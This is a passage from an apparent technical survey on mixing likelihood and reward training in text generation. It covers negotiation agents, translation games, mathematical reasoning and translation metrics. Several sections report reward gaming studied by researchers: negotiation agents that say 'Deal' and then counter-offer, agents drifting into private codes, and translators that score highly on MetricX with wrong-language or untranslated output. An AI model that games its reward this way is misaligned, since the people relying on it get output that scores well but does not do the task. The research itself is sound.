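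Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They give no figures or samples for this, but it makes sense because two agents that learn together can earn points with any code they both understand, whether or not it is English. A frozen partner responds sensibly only to the kind of language it learned from people, so an agent that drifts into a private code gets worse deals.

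When both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human English, so Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed and continued the experiments. Press reports in 2017 described this change to the training procedure as Facebook shutting down bots that had invented their own language.

### What the four-to-one ratio measures

The second safeguard was a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. The learning rate was 0.5 for supervised updates and 0.1 for reward updates, so the four-to-one ratio doesn't mean that the reward had four times the influence. Lewis and colleagues also clipped the gradients, shortening any gradient longer than 1.0 to that length.

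If every gradient reaches the limit, one supervised update moves the parameters by 0.5. Four reward updates move them by 0.4 in total if they all point in the same direction, and typically by only 0.2 if their directions are unrelated. The directions could plausibly be unrelated because each reward update follows a single noisy negotiation, while a supervised update averages over 16 examples. By this calculation, the supervised updates could have had more influence even though there were four times as many reward updates. Their actual relative influence depends on how often the gradients reached the limit, which the paper doesn't report.

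For small steps, alternating between two losses has nearly the same effect as adding them with suitable weights. But in practice, alternating gives each kind of update its own learning rate, batch size and clipping. A negotiation that ends far above or below the average score produces a large reward gradient, which could outweigh the likelihood gradient in a summed loss. With separate clipping, the reward gradient can't move the parameters by more than 0.1.

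The second stage used 4,086 simulated negotiations, so it included about 1,000 supervised updates. Lewis and colleagues did not report a run without the supervised updates, so their results don't show how much these updates added to the protection that the frozen partner provided.

### Stronger against the bot, weaker against people

Lewis and colleagues tested both agents against the supervised agent and against Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom did not seem to notice that they were bargaining with a machine.

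| | Supervised agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | 5.47 | 5.86 |
| Score against the supervised agent | 5.4 to 5.5 | 7.1 to 4.2 |
| Score against people, all negotiations | 4.7 to 5.8 | 4.3 to 5.0 |
| Score against people, agreed deals only | 6.2 to 7.6 | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |

The language stayed close to human usage. Perplexity rose by only 7 percent, and Lewis and colleagues note that some of this increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. In another test, they ranked 2,083 human messages by the probability each agent gave them in context. The message the person had actually written ranked about the same for both, averaging 522nd for the supervised agent and 518th for the reward-trained one.

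After reward training, the agent clearly beat the supervised agent, which it had previously only matched, but it had practised against that opponent. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points, compared with the supervised agent's 4.7. It scored slightly more per deal, 6.4 points instead of 6.2, but reached a deal in only 67 percent of negotiations. It would have needed about 73 percent to match the supervised agent's average.

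These figures do not fit the paper's claim that reward-trained agents "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans", unless the comparison leaves out the negotiations that failed. Planning at decoding time, in which the agent simulates the rest of the negotiation before choosing each message, raised both averages, but the reward-trained agent still scored lower, at 4.6 to the supervised agent's 5.2. The paper reports no standard errors, so the gap of 0.4 without planning could be noise, but it is not evidence that reward training improved scores.

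Lewis and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's tactics. It often repeated the same demand in different words, which works on a partner that eventually gives in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent that also planned ahead tended to begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human data those phrases usually come just before the end of a negotiation, so the simulated partner was likely to accept whatever followed. The agent's sentences were good English, which perplexity measures, but it no longer used "Deal" to mean that the two sides had agreed.

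### A partner that refuses bad deals

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced the problem to the frozen partner. Since about 80 percent of the human dialogues end in agreement, a model that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one simulation, the supervised partner accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and left the other agent with 8 points. An agent that practises against such a partner never learns the consequences of a refusal. When two agents trained this way negotiated with each other, each kept repeating its demands.

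Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changed the reward to

$$U = x_{\text{own}} - 0.75\,|x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{partner}}|$$

where $x$ stands for points. A deal that splits the points 8 to 0 is then worth only 2 to the agent, while a split of 7 to 6 is worth 6.25. The second remedy kept the selfish reward but changed the partner. In place of the supervised agent they used a frozen copy of a reward-trained agent, which held out for good deals. A negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and earned both sides zero.

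About 100 people negotiated with each agent. The scores below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Reward | Frozen training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Supervised agent | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Reward-trained agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Points with fairness term | Supervised agent | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |

The first row shows the original procedure of Lewis and colleagues. A tougher training partner halved the share of failed negotiations and raised the person's score by about 1.5 points. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, because the agent with the tougher partner closed more deals but won fewer points per deal (6.54 compared with 6.96). Chawla and colleagues did not test the supervised agent with people, so their study does not show whether any of these agents would have beaten it.

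The result shows that the frozen partner had two separate effects. It kept the language stable because it did not learn, and it made the agent greedy because it was too agreeable. A different frozen partner can correct the greed while keeping the language stable. Chawla and colleagues also tried training one agent against a range of personalities without a fixed partner, but training became unstable, as Lewis and colleagues had found.

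### Switching by round, and learning from human replies

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das and Kottur, 2017) alternated supervision and reward differently. It trained two agents to play a guessing game in which one agent sees a picture and answers questions about it, and the other asks the questions for several rounds and then picks the picture from a set of images. Das and Kottur pretrained both agents on human dialogues, then moved from supervision to reward one round at a time. MIXER makes the same transition, but in units of words rather than rounds of question and answer.

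Both agents learned from the reward, and they beat agents trained only by supervision. The questioner learned to ask the kind of questions its partner answered well. This makes the pair better at the game, but some of what they learn may be useless with a different partner. In a simpler version with no human data, the agents had only symbols with no fixed meaning, such as X, Y and Z, and invented their own code for shapes and colors. Supervised pretraining gave the picture agents English to start from, but the game did not reward them for keeping it.

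In their adversarial dialogue training, Li and colleagues alternated reward updates with updates on human replies, which earned a fixed reward of 1. They also proposed a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply too, and the chatbot learns from it only if that score beats the baseline. With a baseline of 0.4, the chatbot would learn from a human reply scored 0.9 but not from one scored 0.3. The variant skips human replies that the discriminator misclassifies as machine output, which might be the dull ones. However, it also makes the supervised signal depend on a discriminator that can be wrong, whereas a fixed reward of 1 always trains the chatbot towards human text.

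The size of a supervised update can also vary with the text. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, describes a learning rate based on the average tf-idf of the words in each reply. Tf-idf is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection, so a reply made of common words, such as "I don't know", has less effect on the chatbot.

### Supervision first, then repeated

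None of these groups compared schedules under equal conditions. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) did so in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, using two games played by a speaker and a listener. In the object game, the speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and describes it in six words so that the listener can reconstruct it. The artificial target language has one word for each value. In the picture game, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener picks it out from a set of ten. In both games, the goal was to train a listener to understand an expert speaker of the target language.

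Self-play here means training the agents on their success in the game. Lowe and colleagues did this with an approximation that lets ordinary derivatives pass through the speaker's choice of words, which gives a less noisy gradient than REINFORCE. Their results may not carry over fully, then, to agents that learn from a single score at the end of a conversation.

The first experiment split a fixed set of human or target-language examples between training before self-play and training after it. In both games, using all the examples before self-play worked best. This result went against a common plan in emergent communication research, which was to let agents invent a language first and translate it into a human one later.

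The order of supervision and self-play matters. Suppose that agents need names for a circle, a square and a triangle, and that the only supervised example labels a circle B. If self-play comes first, they may settle on A for the circle, B for the square and C for the triangle. Supervised training then changes the circle's name to B, which is also the square's name, so the game fails. If supervision comes first, the circle is already B, and the agents can succeed in self-play only by choosing two other words for the square and the triangle. They may still choose the wrong ones, but their language works and agrees with the example. Lowe and colleagues observed both patterns in a game with ten words.

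They also tested a best case for starting with self-play. They wrote 50 artificial languages with exactly the same structure as the target language, trained an agent on all of them, and then gave it examples of the target. It still needed three times as many examples to reach 95 percent accuracy as an agent distilled from 50 others that had started with supervision.

The second experiment compared five schedules in the picture game:

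- supervised training until it stops helping, followed by self-play alone
- a random choice at every step, with supervision 75 percent of the time
- a supervised start, followed by alternating blocks of self-play and supervision
- the same blocks, with the speaker frozen after the supervised start
- the same blocks, with the speaker frozen at random half of the time

Self-play alone after a supervised start did much worse than the four schedules that kept returning to the human examples. Freezing the speaker helped slightly, but those four otherwise differed little, and Lowe and colleagues doubted that their ranking would hold on other tasks.

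In Lowe and colleagues' training curves, accuracy on human language usually fell during a block of self-play, then rose during the next supervised block to a higher level than before. They compare self-play to regularization, which constrains a model to stop it from merely memorizing its training data. With 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the alternating method beat supervised training on the same captions. The reward improved the agent's understanding of human language here, whereas most text-generation experiments used likelihood updates to limit the damage done by reward updates.

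### Imitating a teacher in place of human text

Supervised updates need human text that suits the task, and the supply may be small or only loosely related. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used human text only for pretraining. Afterwards, the supervised steps used text that the agents had written themselves:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
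2. Train the teacher on the task for a few thousand steps.
3. Let the teacher write messages for the training examples by greedy decoding.
4. Train the student by likelihood on those messages for a few hundred steps.
5. Let the listener adapt to the new student, then repeat from the first step.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A student trained on only a little of its teacher's output learns the regular patterns and misses many of the oddities. If the teacher has begun to add stray words at random, 200 steps of imitation may be too few for the student to learn to do the same. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model, which assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's in most rounds.

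Their main test was a translation game in which one agent translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the English can drift. Both agents first learned from translated talks, then played the game with image captions. The weighted sum in the table adds a likelihood loss on the original talks to the game's loss at every step. As in the tests by Lowe and colleagues, training used approximate derivatives instead of REINFORCE.

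| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| First agent frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Task training only | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| Weighted sum, likelihood weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| Weighted sum, likelihood weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Weighted sum, likelihood weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Task training alone halved the English score while the German kept improving. In one sample, a caption about a baby smiling at another child ended in a row of full stops. Freezing the first agent fully protected the English but lost almost half of the gain in German, because the two agents had to cooperate. In the bargaining task, the frozen agent was an opponent, so the learning agent could improve even though the frozen one did not.

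Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English at its original level. It scored 0.94 points higher in German and 0.33 lower in English than the weighted sum with a weight of 1, so the weighted sum comes close when its weight is well chosen. When Lu and colleagues showed 22 volunteers the French sentence and two translations, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the weighted sum 63 percent of the time, but with so few comparisons the difference was not significant.

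The imitation steps protect against drift only while they continue. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply. As in news summarization, a good starting point did not prevent drift.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same five researchers, found that the English of agents trained on the weighted sum suddenly and reliably collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger likelihood weight delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. Such a collapse might well not appear in the earlier table, which reports each method at the point where its German was best.

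To look for a cause of the collapse, Lu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the two losses. Early in training the gradients were roughly at right angles, so progress on one loss hardly affected the other. At about the time of the collapse, they began to point in opposite directions. If the cosine of the angle is −0.5, for example, a step that improves the task undoes half of a likelihood step of the same size. Lu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between talks and captions made the losses conflict, but they found only that the conflict and the collapse coincided.

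Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but gave human translations a lower probability than the weighted sum did, because its students received no further training on human text. The follow-up therefore trained the teacher on the weighted sum, while the student still learned by imitating the teacher. This combination achieved the best English BLEU of any method and a similar German score, without a collapse. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than the weighted sum did. Mixing human text directly into the student's training data was much less stable, so the stage at which human text was introduced mattered.

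### Supervised steps for the hardest problems

By 2025, researchers were alternating the two kinds of update in language models that solve mathematical problems. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ReLIFT. The model attempts each problem eight times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. ReLIFT stores these problems in a buffer with correct solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Once the buffer holds a full batch, ReLIFT takes one likelihood step on it and returns to reward training.

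A weak model fails often, so it fills the buffer quickly and gets frequent supervised steps, which become rarer as it improves. Ma and colleagues chose this design after training one model by likelihood and another by reward for 120 steps each. Reward training did better on problems that the original model solved in at least three of eight attempts. Likelihood training did better on problems that the original model never solved, but the trained model lost the ability to solve some of the easier ones.

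The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Huang and colleagues had used for Prefix-RFT. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and one test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training after pretraining | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| Reward only | 46.9 |
| Likelihood only | 49.0 |
| Reward and likelihood in one loss | 48.6 |
| Likelihood, then reward (better of two versions) | 50.8 |
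| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| Supervised step after every reward step | 23.8 |
| Supervised step after every eight reward steps | 49.1 |
| ReLIFT's timing, with easier problems | 45.5 |

The last three rows test the schedule. A supervised step after every reward step left the model worse than it was before any of this training. Ma and colleagues, who did not measure the gradients, think the two objectives conflicted, as Lu and colleagues had suspected in the translation game. Under this schedule, the model's solutions also grew to an average of 6,743 tokens, near the limit of 8,192, compared with 3,502 for ReLIFT. The demonstrations were long, and the model may have copied their length without learning to finish.

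Taking supervised steps at regular intervals avoided the collapse but, with the same number of demonstrations, scored 3.5 points below ReLIFT. Keeping ReLIFT's timing without its hardest problems scored even lower, so the choice of problems seems to have mattered more than the timing. Frequency again seems to have mattered in a smaller test, where mathematics accuracy fell from 49.0 to 41.1 percent when the buffer released a batch at 32 problems instead of 64, making supervised steps more frequent.

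These results support choosing the supervised steps carefully more strongly than they support alternating updates over summing the losses. In the published table, the summed-loss model has the same solution lengths as the likelihood-trained model on all six benchmarks, and the same accuracy on three of them. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so some of those figures may be a copying error. ReLIFT beat the better of pure likelihood and pure reward training by 3.6 points on this model and by 1.0 to 2.7 points on three others. It used about 8,600 demonstrations, while likelihood training used 46,000.

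## Checking whether reward training helped

After reward training, a model can score higher than the likelihood model it started from without writing better text. The metric may be easy to exploit. The gain may also have nothing to do with the specific reward. It may come from longer training, decoder settings that happened to suit the model, or sharper word probabilities, which any reward might have produced.

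### Five checks

A researcher can separate these possibilities with five checks:

1. Score the output on a metric that played no part in training. If the training metric rises and the other one falls, the model may have learned the peculiarities of the first, as when MIXER's ROUGE-2 training lowered BLEU.
2. Measure perplexity on held-out human text, and compare the length and repetition of the output with those of human texts. A rise in perplexity is a sign of language drift. Length shows whether the model cuts its texts short or pads them, and a count of repeated three-word sequences exposes loops.
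3. Ask people to rate fluency separately from adequacy, which is whether the content is right. Low fluency reveals broken sentences like those of the reward-only news summarizer, and high fluency with low adequacy reveals readable text that is wrong.
4. Compare the model with a likelihood model that had the same amount of extra training and equally careful tuning of its decoder. This exposes gains that did not need a reward.
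5. Repeat the reward training with an uninformative reward, such as 1 for every text. If the score rises as much as before, the model did not learn from the reward.

The second metric should have different weaknesses from the first. BLEU and ROUGE both count matching word sequences, so a sentence with one wrong name can score well on both.

Human ratings are noisy. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, had two native German speakers grade translations on three-point scales. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 for fluency and 0.54 for adequacy, where 1 is perfect. When raters graded the same translation twice, their agreement with their own earlier grades was 0.77 and 0.79. Detecting small differences therefore takes many sentences, and the ratings that showed no improvement in Google's refined translator came from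 only 500.

For the fourth check, the settings to tune include beam width, length correction and temperature. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 gives likely words more probability. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, cite an earlier finding that lowering the temperature of a model trained with maximum likelihood could bring gains similar to those from adversarial training.

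The fifth check, in which every text earns a reward of 1, does not work if training subtracts the average reward as a baseline. The average is then also 1, so the margin is zero and the model never changes. The researcher can instead shuffle the real rewards among the texts in each batch, which keeps their size and spread but breaks their connection with quality.

### The same gain from a constant reward

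Choshen and colleagues ran the constant-reward test on a German-English translation model. They pretrained a Transformer with maximum likelihood, then trained it with REINFORCE on expected BLEU, which they estimated by sampling several endings for each partial translation. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, it rose to 30.72.

A constant reward has no effect on the logits on average, for the same reason a baseline adds no bias. But each update makes the sampled word more probable, and the model mostly samples words it already favors. In the earlier invented example, the decoder gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose every word earns a reward of 1 and training takes one full step on the logits. The table includes the entropy, which starts at 0.80. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all words are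 equally likely.

| Sampled word | Chance of sampling it | Probability of A afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.788 | 0.65 |
| B | 20% | 0.394 | 0.95 |
| C | 10% | 0.459 | 1.05 |

Seven in ten updates make the most probable output even more probable, and the average entropy falls to 0.75 even though the average change in every logit is zero. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In the real translation model, training with BLEU as the reward lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82.

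They studied the effect in a simulation that chooses a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting logits taken from a trained translator. After one step with a constant reward, average entropy over 10,000 starting points fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

Another simulation tested whether an informative reward could make the right word the most probable. The right word received a reward of 2, the ten words that the translator initially ranked highest received 1, and all others received 0. Within 100,000 steps, the right word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. It failed to do so from third or fourth place, and when it started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number that Choshen and colleagues estimate translation researchers use. The model rarely samples a low-ranked word, so the word's higher reward rarely affects training,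 while the words with a reward of 1 keep gaining probability.

In the real translator, the reference word already ranked first in about two thirds of positions. In about half of the rest, or a sixth of all positions, it ranked fourth or lower. If the simulation is a fair guide, reward training could hardly correct those cases. After training, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the other top ranks. The run with the constant reward produced a similar pattern.

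The simulation favored reward training in some ways. Its reward had no noise, and its learning rate was 0.1, compared with about 0.0001 in real systems. But its logits belonged to a single context, so it left out a benefit that real networks get from sharing parameters between contexts. In a translation model, rewarding the right word in one sentence can also promote that word in similar sentences.

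Choshen and colleagues also showed that minimum risk training, in the usual version that rescales probabilities within a set of samples, does not maximize the expected reward. Their counterexample has a single parameter $\theta$ and the expected reward

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295 instead. This undercuts the claim by Sakaguchi and colleagues that the method is a form of policy gradient. The practical cost in the example is tiny, since the expected reward falls only from 0.5625 to 0.5605, and the method has often raised BLEU more than REINFORCE has.

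### When the reward does matter

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test under two conditions. In the first, they pretrained a German-English translator on about 159,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, then trained it with rewards on the same data. In the second, they pretrained on 3.9 million pairs from WMT, then trained with rewards on the talks, which were new to the model. The reward was BLEU, and the test sentences came from the talks. The table gives BLEU with beam search, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

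| Training after pretraining | Familiar data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus the running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the human translations | – | 29.38 |

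On familiar data, every method gained less than 0.6 points. In the new domain, REINFORCE with a baseline gained 4.2 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7. The two controls, a constant reward and likelihood training on the model's own translations of the new sentences, gained nothing. The model therefore improved because of the reward scores, and seeing new source sentences was not enough.

The constant reward did sharpen the probabilities. In the new domain, it raised the average probability of the model's top word by 0.52, more than any informative reward did, but lowered that of the reference word by 0.12. A BLEU reward with a baseline raised the top word's probability by 0.43 and the reference word's by 0.10. Translation quality thus depended on which words gained probability.

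Results with greedy decoding also support the conclusion that training did more than sharpen the model's distribution. The greedy decoder always picks the top-ranked word, and sharpening alone cannot change which word that is. REINFORCE with a baseline raised greedy BLEU in the new domain from 19.74 to 24.31, so training must have changed the ranking at many positions.

Rescaling the rewards or subtracting their average makes some of them negative, which lets training make bad translations less likely. This added between 0.9 and 1.9 points in the new domain. Choshen and colleagues had used positive rewards in their main experiment, and their translation model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant to center the rewards on zero. They took this as evidence that the earlier gain came from peakiness.

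The effect of exploration was less clear. Sampling at a higher temperature moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer had hoped. But in the new domain, a temperature of 1.2 lowered BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58, while a temperature of 0.8 raised it to 23.82. A model with little training in a domain may produce too few good translations when it samples more widely.

The general critique that gains come from sharpening instead of the reward does not hold for a model that receives informative rewards in a new domain. A narrower version still applies to familiar data, where a gain of half a BLEU point is weak evidence that the reward helped unless the researcher has run a control. However, Kiegeland and Kreutzer found no gain from a constant reward even on familiar data. Neither group repeated the other's exact setup, so the reason for this disagreement is unknown.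 Both groups agree that reward training needs a pretrained model that already samples some good translations.

In the new-domain experiment, the program computed each BLEU reward from a human translation. Training by likelihood on those same translations gained 9.0 points, more than any reward method. Reward training is therefore more useful when people can score a translation but nobody has written a correct one, which is the situation Kiegeland and Kreutzer wanted to simulate.

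Even a sentence-level score can be optimized without reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues made the count of matching word pairs differentiable by weighting each word by its probability, so they could train the model on the score using ordinary derivatives. If the decoder writes "the cat" with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the pair counts as 0.2 of a match instead of 1. On Chinese-English translation, this raised average BLEU by 1.5 points, about twice the gain from their versions of REINFORCE and minimum risk training.

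### How much damage exposure bias does

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains were largest on unfamiliar text, and earlier studies of exposure bias had found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. Exposure bias was one of the original reasons for training a decoder on its own output. If errors accumulate during generation, a likelihood-trained model should continue a human-written opening much better than one it wrote itself, and the difference should grow with the length of the opening.

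He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this prediction on a Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The model received the first 20 words of an article, then 20 to 60 more words from either the article or its own output, and wrote the next 20. Using the article's words instead of the model's improved automatic scores for quality and diversity by about 1 percent or less, and the difference did not clearly increase as the added text got longer.

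Crowdworkers rated the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60 words of human text, quality averaged 3.61, compared with 3.59 after 60 words from the model. Consistency with the opening averaged 3.93 after human text and 3.80 after model text, a difference of about 3 percent that was roughly the same at every length. Part of this difference may come from the openings, because a continuation can seem less consistent when the text before it is worse.

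The model also recovered from damaged openings. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human-written opening, BLEU was about 6 to 9 percent lower than with the intact text, but the output improved as the model kept writing. In one sample, the model wrote text with recognizable grammar after an opening of random words. He and colleagues suggest that such recovery keeps errors from accumulating. They published a later version of the work as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

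They also questioned the word "bias". Likelihood training minimizes the KL divergence from the distribution of human texts to the distribution the model samples from at test time. A model that reached the minimum would write exactly like people and would have no exposure bias. The mismatch can therefore matter only to the extent that the model has learned imperfectly.

A model that ignores all earlier words would pass these tests while writing nonsense, as He and colleagues point out. The results also may not carry over to translation, because a translation has to match its source, whereas a continuation of a Wikipedia article can go in many directions. A translation model might become fluent again after a mistake without returning to the right meaning.

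Wang and Sennrich found that kind of failure in a German-English translation model that they trained on medical texts and tested on computing manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The likelihood-trained model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." It translated a line from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines", a common warning on medicines.

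To see whether exposure bias contributed, they continued training with minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own translations. Models pretrained with label smoothing gave these results:

| | Likelihood only | After minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, unfamiliar domains | 33% | 26% |
| BLEU, unfamiliar domains | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| BLEU, medical texts | 58.9 | 58.8 |

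On medical texts, the likelihood model hallucinated in only about 1 percent of its translations. The method reduced hallucinations in unfamiliar domains by about a fifth, a statistically significant difference with 500 ratings per model. BLEU on medical texts did not rise, so a researcher who tested only on the training domain would have concluded that the method did nothing. The gain may have been much smaller than Kiegeland and Kreutzer's because this model trained only on medical texts, whereas theirs received rewards in the new domain.

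Wang and Sennrich then investigated how the likelihood model could drift so far from the source. They compared the probability it gave to each word of a correct translation with that of each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. In unfamiliar domains, the model gave the correct translation clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the two about the same probability because it relied more on the words already written than on the source, so once it had begun a medical warning, the source did little to correct it. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favor of the correct translation.

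This also explains why a wider beam search can make translations worse. When the decoder keeps more partial sentences, a bad opening is more likely to survive the first few steps, and a fluent continuation may then give it the highest total probability. The likelihood model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent with greedy decoding to 39 percent with a beam of 50. For the model trained with minimum risk training, the same change raised the rate from 24 to 32 percent.

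Only part of the fall in hallucinations reflects an improvement in meaning. Raters found some translations more adequate, but others left the category because they were less fluent. In the line from the Koran, the new model replaced the warning about machines with "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a broken German word. Wang and Sennrich prefer this to a fluent hallucination because it at least attempts to translate the source, but only separate ratings of fluency and adequacy can show whether hallucinations fell because translations became less fluent.

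Minimum risk training also changes the loss and adds training time, so its success is indirect evidence about exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich did not report a model given the same amount of extra likelihood training. Shao and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by training on their word-pair score with two kinds of decoder input. BLEU on the development set rose by about 0.5 points over the likelihood model when the decoder received the true previous words, and by nearly one more point when it continued from its own greedy choices. Both runs used the same loss, so the second gain probably came from training the decoder to continue from its own output.

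Together, the studies suggest that exposure bias does little harm to open-ended writing on familiar subjects and more harm to translation, especially in unfamiliar domains. Tests of whether reward training has fixed exposure bias should therefore include text unlike the training data.

### New abilities or better odds

Since 2025, researchers have asked a version of Choshen and colleagues' question about large language models that solve mathematical and programming problems. Reward training clearly raises the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

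The main test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. In an invented example, a model solves one problem in 20 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. After reward training, it solves the first in 90 percent and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

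The trained model solves more than four times as many problems as the original model on the first attempt, but the original solves almost twice as many when each model has 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover on every benchmark they tested, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, before reward training than after it. As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The original models already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems that a model could solve.

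A smaller experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) had a similar result. Reward training of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The two pass@64 scores would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the model solved just one fewer problem after training.

Lucky guesses are the main weakness of pass@k in mathematics. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning and answer are both correct. By that measure, reward training led to more correct reasoning at every number of attempts, and the improvement appeared early in training.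 This is the strongest result against the view that reward training only concentrates probability.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original and reward-trained models each solved 25 such problems. The original model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the original model did so for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because the original models still overtook the trained ones and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

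Even if ordinary reward training only concentrates probability, a combined method may do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when a model never solves a problem, it needs outside help before the reward becomes informative. Demonstrations are one source of help. A model trained with Prefix-RFT, which uses parts of worked solutions, solved slightly more AIME problems than one trained only on reward, even with about 2,000 attempts per problem. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that models can learn new solutions from a teacher.

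### Exploiting learned translation metrics

Translation researchers now often use neural networks as metrics in place of BLEU. MetricX, for example, can score a translation from −25 to 0 by comparing it with the source sentence, so it needs no human translation. These metrics agree much better with human ratings than word overlap does, but reward training can still produce bad translations that they score highly.

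Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show several of these with an English sentence about safety in gymnastics, which the model was supposed to translate into Chinese:

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Chinese version used as the reference | −2.91 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with invented additions | −2.05 |

The Korean translation and the one with additions both scored higher than the reference, and the English paraphrase scored almost as well. The Korean translation also scored higher than the reference on xCOMET, another learned metric, by 97.90 to 89.97. Using xCOMET to check a model trained on MetricX would therefore miss this fault. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues trained models on such scores alone, the models for some language pairs learned to repeat the source sentence without translating it.

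*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar failure on a large scale. After standard reward training with two reward functions, about 70 percent of a model's Chinese translations were not in Chinese. The paper's method, which handles the two rewards differently, reduced this to 5.6 percent. An automatic language check would have revealed the problem immediately and belongs with the checks of length and repetition.

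The same tool can also repair the reward. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues defined

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x, y) + 20\,F(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

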